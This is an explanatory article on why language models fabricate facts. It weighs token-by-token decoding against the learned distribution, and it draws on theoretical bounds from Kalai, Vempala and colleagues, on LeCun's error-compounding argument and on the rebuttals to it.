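# Why language models fabricate facts: token-by-token generation or the learned distribution

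## What a language model learns and what the decoder adds

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, and developers train it on a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Their answers are fluent and often right, but sometimes include an invented detail, such as a date of birth, a court decision or the title of a thesis. Most researchers call this hallucination, and they disagree about its cause. Some blame the way models generate text, because nearly all current models write one short unit at a time and never erase what they have written. Others blame what the model learned during training.

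In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn.

### Fabrication and its neighbours

Those three dates are fabrications, meaning specific, plausible and false claims that a model states as true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) got three more when they asked chatbots what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of the chatbots abstained by giving an answer such as "I don't know" instead of a guess.

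"Hallucination" is a looser word, used for errors with quite different causes. A model can repeat a falsehood from its training data, such as the old claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from confabulation, in which a claim is wrong and also arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random draws. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D. A learned misconception, by contrast, comes out the same on every run. Rerunning the model can't separate the two kinds of error if it writes without any randomness, because it will then repeat an invented date every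 time too.

A model can also contradict a document in its prompt. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the regulator approved it in 2019. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls this intrinsic hallucination. It uses "extrinsic hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the training data, such as a description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. The paper distinguishes both from plain factual error. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date if it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, but it has not invented anything. Fabrication is close to extrinsic hallucination, except that the claim must also be false.

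Calculation errors are another kind of error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 across ten trials. The word is in the question, so a missing fact can't explain the error. The model processes the word in chunks, roughly D/EEP/SEE/K, which hide the separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D.

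### Tokens and training

Language models read and write text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. An autoregressive model gives a probability to every possible next token based on the prefix, which is the prompt plus the text written so far. After "The dog barked at the", for example, a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" (Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*). Whichever token comes next joins the prefix, and the model computes new probabilities. Lemley and Cooper note that diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text over repeated passes, are becoming more common, but autoregressive models still dominate.

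The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers collect text from some distribution p, the writing that people actually produce, and adjust the model's weights (its numerical parameters) until its own distribution p̂ gives that text high probability. They do this by minimising the average loss, −log p̂(x), over the training texts x. A text to which the model gives probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one to which it gives 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The formula does not measure whether a text is true. Giving probability to a false birthday raises the loss only because it leaves less probability for the texts that did occur.

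The result is a base model. Base models tend to be well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assign to answers match how often those answers are right. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers assigned a probability of 0.7 are right. In OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

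Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which uses examples or rewards. Reinforcement learning is one form of it. Post-training can move probability from a guess to an abstention, though OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that it has not fully eliminated the problem. This training changes the probabilities, but the model is still a probability distribution over whole texts, which is what "the learned distribution" means.

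### Decoders

A distribution isn't yet a text. To get one, somebody has to choose a decoder, the rule that turns probabilities into actual tokens. Lemley and Cooper insist on the split. Training leaves behind a fixed distribution, and if the same prompt then yields different outputs on different runs, the variation comes from the decoder. (Commercial products add further machinery, such as filters on the output.)

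Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three candidates for the next token. Plain sampling draws each candidate with its assigned probability. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, the three probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Top-p (nucleus) sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. With p = 0.9, it drops the third candidate and draws the other two with probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.33.

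How much the choice of decoder matters depends on how the model spreads probability across tokens. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the words "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", and greedy decoding produced the text of the first Harry Potter novel word for word. At each step the most likely token had a very high probability, so over a short stretch sampling would have produced nearly the same text. For an obscure person's birthday, by contrast, hundreds of dates each have a small probability, and the decoder determines which one the reader gets.

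### One draw or many

The probability of a whole text follows from the next-token probabilities by the chain rule:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the text x, and each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. This identity holds for every probability distribution over texts, including those not intended for generating text from left to right.

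Suppose a model completing "Her birthday is" gives "March" a probability of 0.2 and, after "March", gives "3" a probability of 0.05. "March 3" then has probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so plain sampling produces it about 100 times in 10,000 runs. A second machine could instead store a list of all complete dates with the same joint probabilities and draw a whole date at once. It would also produce "March 3" about 100 times in 10,000 draws. The same is true of every other date, so nobody who saw only the outputs could tell the two apart.

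The second machine would therefore fabricate as often as the first. If E is the set of false answers, the error rate under plain sampling is p̂(E), the sum of the probabilities of the answers in E, which doesn't depend on the order in which an answer is written. If the true birthday also has probability 0.01 and every other answer is a wrong date, both machines have an error rate of 99%.

Kalai and colleagues likewise write that, statistically, word-by-word generation matters no more than the fact that human speakers also produce one word at a time. They add that this argument ignores computation and that a particular architecture can introduce errors of its own. For example, a model that must settle on a month before it has worked out the day might learn a worse distribution than a model that could work on both together. Generating in steps would then be the cause of the extra errors, but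 they would be in the learned distribution, so a new decoder that sampled whole dates from that distribution would not remove them.

The equivalence is also limited to plain sampling. In the same example, suppose "October" has a probability of 0.15 and "12" has a probability of 0.5 after "October", so "October 12" has a probability of 0.075. Greedy decoding picks "March" because it is the more likely month. If no day has a probability above 0.05 after "March", the resulting date has a probability of at most 0.01. The mode, or single most probable complete answer, is "October 12", which is more than seven times as probable. A decoder can therefore do harm by itself, but experiments are needed to show whether it does so often enough to matter.

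### Three candidate sources

The learned distribution may assign probability to false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens even when the training text contains no errors, because no pattern lets a model infer a birthday that the text mentions once or never. They prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. Models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong, because the text mentions them often. If a model spreads its probability over the calendar, any decoder that produces a date will nearly always produce a wrong one, so on this account DeepSeek's three dates are about what one should expect.

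Alternatively, the distribution may be good enough and the decoder may introduce the error. The sotorasib answers could fit this description. To use invented numbers, if a model gave the right target a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3, plain sampling would err in about three runs out of ten and greedy decoding in none. Surveys disagree about which kind of decoding is at fault. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) holds that top-p and top-k sampling raise the risk of drawing improbable tokens from the tail of the distribution, and *HIDE and Seek* (2025) reports a similar link between random decoding and hallucination. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, lists greedy search and low temperature among the causes. Both views can be right about different questions, because sampling can miss the most likely token when it is true, while greedy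 decoding always picks it, even when it is false. Top-p and top-k are risky only in comparison with greedy decoding, since both cut off the tail and so draw fewer improbable tokens than plain sampling does.

Another effect is commitment, in which later tokens stay consistent with an early one even when it is wrong. *Hallucinations in LLMs* describes a biography in which the model picks "doctor" for a historical figure who was a lawyer, then generates a false life story to match. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, treats commitment as the central mechanism and rejects the view that fabrication is simply a gap in knowledge. In long answers from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, claims that followed an unsupported claim were themselves unsupported more often than claims that followed a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters)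 and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Some of this may be clustering, since a model with few facts about a person will err repeatedly even if one error doesn't cause the next. To control for that, Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mix supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. The control is partial, because a mixed answer can still pass from a well-documented part of someone's life to an obscure one.

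Commitment can be broken down into the other two causes. By the chain rule, the probability of the false biography is the probability of "doctor" times the probability of the medical career given "doctor". The decoder chose "doctor", either by an unlucky draw or because it was the most likely token. The second factor is a learned probability like any other. A model could correct the error by giving high probability to a continuation such as "or rather, a lawyer". It usually gives such continuations very little, because people who write that someone was a doctor seldom take it back in the next clause, and pretraining trains a model to match what people write.

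Cossio lists a related problem, exposure bias, as a cause of cascading errors. In pretraining, the prefix always comes from the training text, but in use the model continues its own output, including its mistakes, and it may have learned poor probabilities for prefixes that contain them. This is also a defect in the learned distribution, but it shows only when a decoder produces such a prefix.

The machine with the list would produce these false biographies at the same rate, because their joint probabilities already include every continuation of "doctor". But committing to one wrong word can lead to ten false sentences, so a count of false claims may look far worse than a count of answers with at least one error.

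Experimenters can separate the three sources by changing one thing and holding the rest constant. The table shows what they would expect to find if each source were the main one.

| Main source | Change the decoder, keep the model | Change the prefix | Change the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned distribution | Small effect: greedy decoding still yields false facts, only the same ones each time | Removing one false claim leaves later, unrelated claims about as unreliable as before | Large effect: more repetition of a fact, or training to abstain, lowers the rate |
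| Decoder | Large effect: a better rule brings out true answers that the model already favours | Small effect: the next draw carries the same risk as the last | Helps only by making the probabilities sharper, so that a poor rule does less harm |
| Commitment | Helps where it prevents the first wrong token, and little after that | Large effect: removing the wrong token rescues the rest, and inserting one spoils an answer that would have been right | Practice at retracting errors lowers the rate without any new facts |

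## Theory: why a well-fitted model fabricates in any order of writing

Under plain sampling, a model's error rate is p̂(E), the total probability it gives to false answers. To attribute fabrication to the learned distribution, we therefore have to explain why training would leave p̂(E) well above zero even if every sentence in the training text were true. A model could avoid falsehoods by only reciting documents from an error-free training set, or by answering "I don't know" to everything. But Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain assumptions, a model that predicts text well can't do either, and must fabricate at a rate close to the share of facts that its training text mentions exactly once.

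### Predicting text and stating facts

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews praised it. People often write such posts, so a phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", and a good predictor must spread some probability over a huge number of similar sentences with other names, meals and days. When someone uses the same model to write such a post, it draws one of these sentences, almost all of which are false. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, because the model has no rule for working out what Wilkins ate. They call facts such as 572 < 120,523 systematic, because a model can get them right by learning how numbers work.

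The proof requires the model to be calibrated, but calibration over tokens isn't enough. Trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are calibrated token by token and produce mostly gibberish. Kalai and Vempala therefore add up the probabilities of all the texts that express the same claim. They call a model calibrated if the claims it generates with probability z also have an average probability of z in naturally occurring text. Calibration is a weak requirement, since a weather forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every morning is also calibrated.

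### Facts that appear once

A calibrated model must assign some probability to claims that don't appear in its training text, because new text will contain some of them. Statisticians call the right amount the missing mass, which is the probability that the next item from a source hasn't appeared before. In 1953 I. J. Good published an estimate of it that originated with Alan Turing: the number of items seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations.

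Suppose the training text contains 1,000 birthday notices, and 200 of them concern people who appear in no other notice. If we set one notice aside at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the other 999 don't mention its subject. That notice is as good a sample of future notices as any, so about 20 per cent of future notices should concern people who are new to the model. A calibrated model gives roughly that much probability to birthdays outside its training text. Since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, nearly all of that probability falls on false claims.

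Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent over possible training sets of n documents:

fabrication rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The third term is tiny for most arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch, because far more false claims than true ones can be made about them. The proof assumes that each document contains at most one claim, that all the claims are true, that the model writes without a prompt and, most importantly, that every unseen claim is equally likely to be true.

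The floor differs from one kind of fact to another. If half of all lunch posts report something that no other post reports, about half of the lunches that a calibrated model describes will be false. Titles of articles and books usually appear more than once, because authors list them on their CVs and several indexes copy them. Kalai and Vempala conclude that the statistics of pretraining don't require a model to invent references, although models are notorious for doing so. They suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model's weights also have to store much else.

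This is a serious restriction. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. DeepSeek placed it at Harvard in 2005 and Llama at MIT in 2007, but it is from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. A dissertation title probably appears on the web more than once, so the count of facts seen once doesn't readily explain these answers.

### Writing answers and checking them

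Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang gave a more general argument in a September 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in April 2026 under a new title. They compare writing a valid answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. If a model would do poorly at judging, it must also make errors when it writes.

A finite set of plausible texts is divided into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Real text comes from the distribution p, which by assumption never produces an error. In the judging task, the judge sees a valid text drawn from p half the time and an error drawn uniformly at random from E the other half.

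A language model doesn't output verdicts, but it does assign a probability p̂(x) to each text x, and a threshold turns this into a verdict. The model counts as accepting x if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as rejecting it otherwise. (A model that put all its probability on errors and spread it evenly would give each of them exactly 1/|E|.) Call the share of the mixture that this judge gets wrong err_iiv, for "is it valid". Then for any model,

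err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

On the left, err is p̂(E), the rate at which the model writes errors. The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If A is the set of texts above the threshold, then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the gap between the probability the model gives those texts as a group and the probability they have in real text.

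The proof handles the two sides of the threshold separately. Above it, the judge's only mistakes are accepting errors as valid. Each of these errors has a probability of 1/(2|E|) in the mixture, but the model writes it with a probability greater than 1/|E|. The model's total probability of writing an error above the threshold is therefore at least twice the judge's probability of making a mistake there.

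Below the threshold, the judge's only mistakes are rejecting valid texts. Let B be the set of all texts on this side. Real text contains no errors, so the rejected valid texts have a total probability of p(B)/2 in the mixture, and doubling this gives p(B). The model gives B a probability within δ of p(B). Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability for B, because there are at most |V| of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, belongs to errors. Adding the two sides gives the bound.

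Suppose a model doesn't know a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore classifies every date as invalid, including the right one, so it is wrong on the valid half of the mixture and err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the true error rate is 364/365, both of which are 99.7 per cent.

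Now suppose the model puts all its probability on 3 March, and the true date is different. The set A contains only 3 March, which has probability 1 in the model and 0 in real text, so δ is 1. With δ this large, the bound drops to zero and no longer guarantees any errors, even though the model is wrong every time.

### Why training keeps δ small

The conclusion therefore depends on the size of δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a sizeable δ could easily lower its loss.

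Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 60 per cent of real text, but the model gives them 70 per cent of its probability. Suppose we then multiply the probability of each of these texts by a factor s and rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is 0.1, which is the gap between the two shares. Because the slope is positive, lowering s reduces the loss, until s is about 0.64 and the group's share has fallen to 60 per cent. So a model with a δ of 0.1 hasn't reached a minimum of the loss, provided its network is flexible enough to make this one crude adjustment.

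The model that recites its training set fails on the same measure because it gives no probability to anything new. Its δ is roughly the missing mass, and its loss on a real but unseen document is infinite.

There is less empirical support. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was better calibrated before reinforcement learning than after it, but those measurements are from 2023 and now outdated. They also come from a multiple-choice test, where the only possible answers are A, B, C and D. Kalai and Vempala, who reprint the plots, point out that this differs from the calibration over generated claims that their theorem requires.

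In principle, δ is simple to measure directly by sampling texts from real data and from the model, then comparing the shares that lie above the threshold. For free text, though, someone would first have to decide which wordings express the same claim. Kalai and Vempala think measuring calibration in their sense may be intractable, and that it would be easier to test in synthetic settings where every fact has one standard wording. For large models writing freely, the case for a small δ rests mainly on the argument about the loss.

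### The singleton rate

With the reduction in hand, Kalai and colleagues extended the earlier result to a model that answers questions and may abstain. In their setting, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of candidates and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The training data contain N examples, some of which answer their question and some of which say "I don't know", which counts as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, any training method produces a model for which

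err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, or 364 for birthdays.

Training can't depend on the answer to a question that the data never answer, so the proof can treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. The model will then misjudge half of the mixture on average, whichever dates it accepts for an unknown person. Doubling that half gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

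Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with birthdays. They say that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model should fabricate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. This figure leaves out the correction terms, which lower the bound more when there are fewer training examples. With a hundred million examples, the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18 per cent, before subtracting δ. With a million examples, it is below 8 per cent.

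It is also easy to misread which facts go wrong. The errors in the proof fall on people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and the people it has seen once serve only to estimate how many of those there are. A model with a perfect memory would get every singleton right. In fact, Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated method that memorises the answers in its data and errs at no more than about the singleton rate, so calibration doesn't force errors on facts that the model has read. A real model may also forget facts that it has read once, which would add errors above the floor. (Miao and Kearns have since tested the link between singletons, calibration and fabrication empirically.)

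The error rate is an average over the questions in the training data. The rate a user sees will be far below the singleton rate if they ask only about Einstein, and far above it if they ask only about private individuals.

### The order of writing

Kalai and colleagues claim that none of this relies on next-word prediction, and the proof supports them, since it uses only the probabilities of whole texts and never refers to tokens or their order. Kalai and Vempala also note that, by the chain rule, training on next tokens is mathematically the same task as training on whole documents. Two models with the same learned distribution therefore have the same floor, even if one writes from left to right and the other fills in its answer in a random order.

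But a minimum rate of fabrication doesn't rule out that left-to-right writing adds more. The equivalence ignores how much computation writing takes, and Kalai and Vempala accept that a transformer, the type of network behind most current models, might begin a sentence it can't finish truthfully because it can't compute far enough ahead.

In the general bound, such failures increase err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a trigram model that must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". Since it uses only the preceding words "out of" in both cases, it must be wrong at least half the time. A model with a longer context would easily get both right, because the data aren't missing any facts it needs. Architecture can therefore matter a great deal for errors of this kind, but it can't help with an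 arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, that the data don't contain, because no amount of computation can recover it.

Decoders are a bigger gap in the theory, because the theorem's error rate is the rate under plain sampling. A decoder that always returns the most probable answer in effect creates a new distribution, with all the probability on one text. The inequality still holds for this distribution, but nobody trained it to match real text, so its δ can be close to 1 and the bound can be vacuous, as in the 3 March case.

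Such a decoder helps when the model already favours the true answer, as in the sotorasib example. If all the dates are equally probable, it can help only by abstaining. A mode-seeking decoder will abstain if "I don't know" is more probable than any single date.

### Giving up calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, narrow this gap. They find that poor calibration alone doesn't help a model avoid fabrication. In their analysis, fabrication depends on innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They assume that the training data are all true, so a model that fabricates must innovate. Conversely, a model that innovates will fabricate with high probability.

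The second half follows from counting. Suppose that at most K statements are true, that |U| statements don't appear in the training data, and that each of those is equally likely to be true. Any unseen statement then has at most a K/|U| chance of being true, which is tiny if falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. This holds whether the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements or puts it all on one.

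Das and Srivastava define a language model as any procedure that turns training data into a distribution over statements. A trained network combined with a greedy or mode-seeking decoder fits that definition, so their result applies to decoders that Kalai and colleagues' bound doesn't usefully cover. When a person's birthday is missing from the training data, even a better decoder is choosing among dates that are nearly all wrong.

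Without an extra assumption, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training set grows, which left some hope that enough data would eliminate fabrication. Das and Srivastava's bounds are stronger on this point because they depend on the innovation rate, not the size of the training set. More data can still help by leaving less unseen, but any remaining innovation still carries a risk of fabrication.

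The framework's weak point is its definition of a fact. A statement counts as true if the source of the training text could have produced it, and as a hallucination otherwise. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain is a hallucination. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true also rules out inference. A model that has learned to add can write a correct sum it has never read, but the assumption makes that sum no more likely to be true than a random guess at someone's birthday. The close link between innovation and fabrication is therefore convincing for arbitrary facts, but it doesn't necessarily apply to everything new that a model writes.

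### Abstention and breadth

These results don't make fabrication inevitable for every possible system. A model that matched p exactly would be calibrated and make no errors, although Kalai and colleagues note that learning it would take a prohibitive amount of data. A much simpler program could also avoid fabrication by using a database of answers and a calculator, and outputting "I don't know" for everything else. Kalai and colleagues give this example in reply to writers who hold that hallucination is inevitable, including Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli in 2024. They claim it is inevitable only for base models.

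The bound allows for such a program through δ. Suppose that real text answers 80 per cent of birthday questions and abstains on the others, while the model always abstains. Its δ is then 0.8, which cancels the 0.8 from 2·err_iiv. The model avoids errors because it no longer imitates the text. Post-training can also give up some imitation to reduce errors, and Kalai and colleagues say in OpenAI's summary of the work that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. They attribute much of the guessing that assistants still do to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

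Abstaining reduces coverage, and a separate line of theory studies that loss. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) considered a learner that sees valid strings from an unknown language and gets no feedback on its errors. Gold's 1967 results imply that this learner can't in general identify the language, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still reach a point after which every new string it produces is valid.

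A learner can avoid errors by producing only what every plausible rule allows. Suppose it has seen the numbers 4, 8 and 16, and the hidden rule might be "even numbers", "multiples of 4" or "powers of 2". The number 32 is valid under all three rules, while 6 is valid only under the first. A learner that sticks to powers of 2 from 4 up never makes an error, but if the rule is "even numbers" it will never produce 6, 10 or 12.

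According to Kalai and colleagues, this work and a 2025 paper by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas show that, for many classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The second problem is called mode collapse. The result doesn't depend on the order of writing either, but it only concerns what is possible and doesn't quantify how much breadth a chatbot would have to give up to reach a given error rate.

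A chatbot that declines to guess an arbitrary fact, such as an unknown birthday, gives up one right answer for every 364 wrong ones it avoids. Abstaining is much less attractive when the model is unsure but usually right. If its guesses are correct 60 per cent of the time, abstaining on all of them loses three right answers for every two errors it prevents.

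## Theory: whether errors compound with every token

A minimum rate of fabrication applies whatever order a model generates text in, but generating it left to right could still add errors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that it adds so many that autoregressive models are doomed. His argument takes one line of algebra, and most of the dispute since has been about its assumptions.

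### LeCun's formula

Imagine the correct answers to a question as a tree that branches wherever more than one next token is acceptable. In posts that the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun defines e as the probability that a generated token leaves this tree. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1 per cent, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens, and a 500-token answer is right less than 1 per cent of the time. If e is 0.1 per cent, the chance halves about every 700 tokens, and a 500-token answer is right 61 per cent of the time. Better training therefore allows longer answers by lowering e, but for any fixed e the chance of a correct answer still goes to zero as answers grow.

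LeCun gave the same explanation of hallucination in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. He added that developers can fine-tune a model on the questions most people ask, perhaps 80 per cent of them, but can't cover the enormous remainder. This is a separate argument about what the training covered, because a model that produced whole answers at once would be just as unprepared for an unusual question.

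In 2023, LeCun's proposed remedy was to make language models non-autoregressive while keeping them fluent. In the interview he described a system that first searches for an abstract representation of a good answer by minimising a score for how badly the answer fits the prompt (an energy-based model). A simple autoregressive decoder then puts the result into words. So LeCun accepts token-by-token writing, provided the system has already chosen the content. The Decoder reports that his main objection was again to autoregressive prediction in a later debate with Adam Brown, who expects more data and computing power to keep improving the models.

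### Constant, independent and permanent errors

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists its three assumptions: the error probability e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one.

The first assumption matters less than it may seem. Risk does vary between tokens. After "She was born in Warsaw in", the year is a risky token and the full stop after it is not. If only five tokens in a 100-token answer carry a 1 per cent risk, the answer is right 95 per cent of the time, whereas a 1 per cent risk at every token would give 37 per cent. That gap comes from the average risk per token, which is 20 times lower in the first case, and putting that average into the formula also gives 95 per cent. Unevenness does change how length affects accuracy, because an answer can be many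 tokens longer without containing more risky ones.

LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption", and his New York University seminar slides, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, also state the assumption. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its topics and e is 2 per cent on the other half. The average e is 1 per cent, so the formula predicts that 13 per cent of the model's 200-token answers will be correct. In fact 51 per cent will be, because the errors are concentrated in answers that already contain one.

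Whether errors are permanent depends on what counts as a correct answer. One false birthday makes an answer wrong if every statement must be true, but if only the last line counts, as in a maths problem, a model can make a mistake and still recover. Fridman suggested that training data might pull the process back towards the truth, a reply that Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, finds completely reasonable. A commenter quoted in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, argues that the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer, because models that write out their working sometimes reach a wrong answer and then correct it.

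This refutes the claim that errors can only accumulate. Working through a problem helps less with fabrication, because it can expose an arithmetic mistake but can't supply a birthday the model never learned. At best, the extra text gives the model a chance to abstain.

Miranda replaces the permanent error with a chain of two states, on track and off track, and a probability of returning at each step. Suppose a model leaves the track with probability 1 per cent per token and returns with probability 10 per cent. After 100 tokens, it has a 91 per cent chance of being on track, and that figure stays about the same as the text gets longer. LeCun's formula gives 37 per cent after 100 tokens and keeps falling. Both figures are right, because LeCun's is the chance that the model has never left the track. The higher figure is the relevant one for a proof that the model can repair. In a biography,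 the roughly eight tokens that it wrote while off track, on average, also matter.

Something has to cause the return. Miranda has in mind a checker such as the one in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, which rejects an invalid step so that the language model can back up and try again. Miranda proposes measuring how success falls with length in such systems to see which model of errors fits better, but the post reports no result. Most facts about private people have no such checker, so even if the two-state model clearly fit better on proofs, that would tell us little about errors on birthdays.

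### Accumulation without the formula

Majumdar's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) reaches a pessimistic conclusion without assuming independent errors. Majumdar argues that every task has a ceiling on reliability, set by how much of the uncertainty about the output the context can resolve, and that autoregressive generation lowers this ceiling at a rate that depends on how strongly the output tokens are correlated. This account is more realistic than one that uses a single e for all tasks. By the chain rule, though, any loss specific to autoregressive models must come from the probabilities they learn or from the decoder.

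Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, start from published scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as developers add parameters, data or computation. With an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous, cutting the loss tenfold takes ten billion times the resources. They suspect that the network's nonlinear layers cause this slow improvement by turning Gaussian inputs into outputs that can have extreme values much more often. On their account, the mechanism that lets a model learn also makes it prone to accumulating errors.

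But this mechanism works through the network's layers and its training data, so it would also affect a model that wrote in some other order. The loss is also a poor measure of false claims, and Coveney and Succi warn against treating it as an ordinary approximation error. Even a perfect model would have a substantial loss on posts about strangers' lunches, because nobody can predict what they ate. Developers therefore don't need to cut the loss tenfold to cut fabrication tenfold, and a model that learned to abstain could do so with hardly any change in size. Coveney and Succi suggest a workaround similar to Miranda's, in which the language model proposes steps and other components evaluate them.

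### Twenty claims in any order

Even if the probability of an error-free text fell exponentially with length, that wouldn't show that token-by-token generation caused the errors. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, and each is right with probability 0.95 regardless of the others. The probability that all of them are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. A longer biography is less likely to be entirely right because it makes more claims, and this is true whether the model writes them from first to last, in reverse or all at once.

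Now suppose that errors do compound, so that each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true until the first false one and only an 80 per cent chance afterwards. The share of perfect biographies is still 36 per cent, because the lower reliability applies only after a false claim. But the expected number of false claims rises from 1 to about 2.1. A plot of only the share of perfect answers against length would therefore show the same curve whether or not errors compound.

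Compounding predicts a higher error rate per claim after an earlier error, but clustering, which also complicates Chakrabarti's figures, would produce the same pattern. In the model that errs on only half its topics, a first error means the topic is in the weak half, so the risk for each later token is 2 per cent rather than the average 1 per cent. To tell the two apart, experimenters must insert or remove an error while keeping the topic fixed.

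### Prefixes the model wrote itself

In pretraining, a model learns to continue text written by people, but in use it also has to continue text it wrote itself. This mismatch, called exposure bias, is a way errors could cause more errors. Razied, a LessWrong commenter who defended LeCun, uses chess commentary as an example. A model may write that the queen was captured when it was not. This mistake doesn't appear in chess books, so the training text has few examples of what should follow it. The model continues as if the queen were gone, and the commentary becomes even less like anything a person would write.

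Exposure bias explains incoherent text better than it explains fabrication. If a model wrongly calls a lawyer a doctor, the resulting prefix looks normal, because the training text describes many real doctors. The model has had plenty of practice continuing such text, so the false career it writes next is fluent. Commitment to an early error can therefore lead to fabrication without any exposure bias. Even a model that handled its own strange text perfectly would still continue the false biography.

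Razied later tried the chess example on GPT-4, which played legally until well into a game and then suggested three illegal moves at once. The moves before that were legal, so an earlier illegal move didn't cause the failure. Keeping track of the pieces may be harder over a long game.

A more mathematical defence of LeCun in the LessWrong exchange is that if a model's next-token probabilities differ at all from those of human writers, its long texts become exponentially improbable as human writing. Suppose that people choose "large" over "big" 60 per cent of the time and a model chooses each half the time. After 500 such choices, a typical text from the model is about 600 million times less probable, by human habits, than a typical human text. But the model's text may contain no false statements. The rebuttal objects more generally that long texts can diverge in probability while both remain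 coherent and true.

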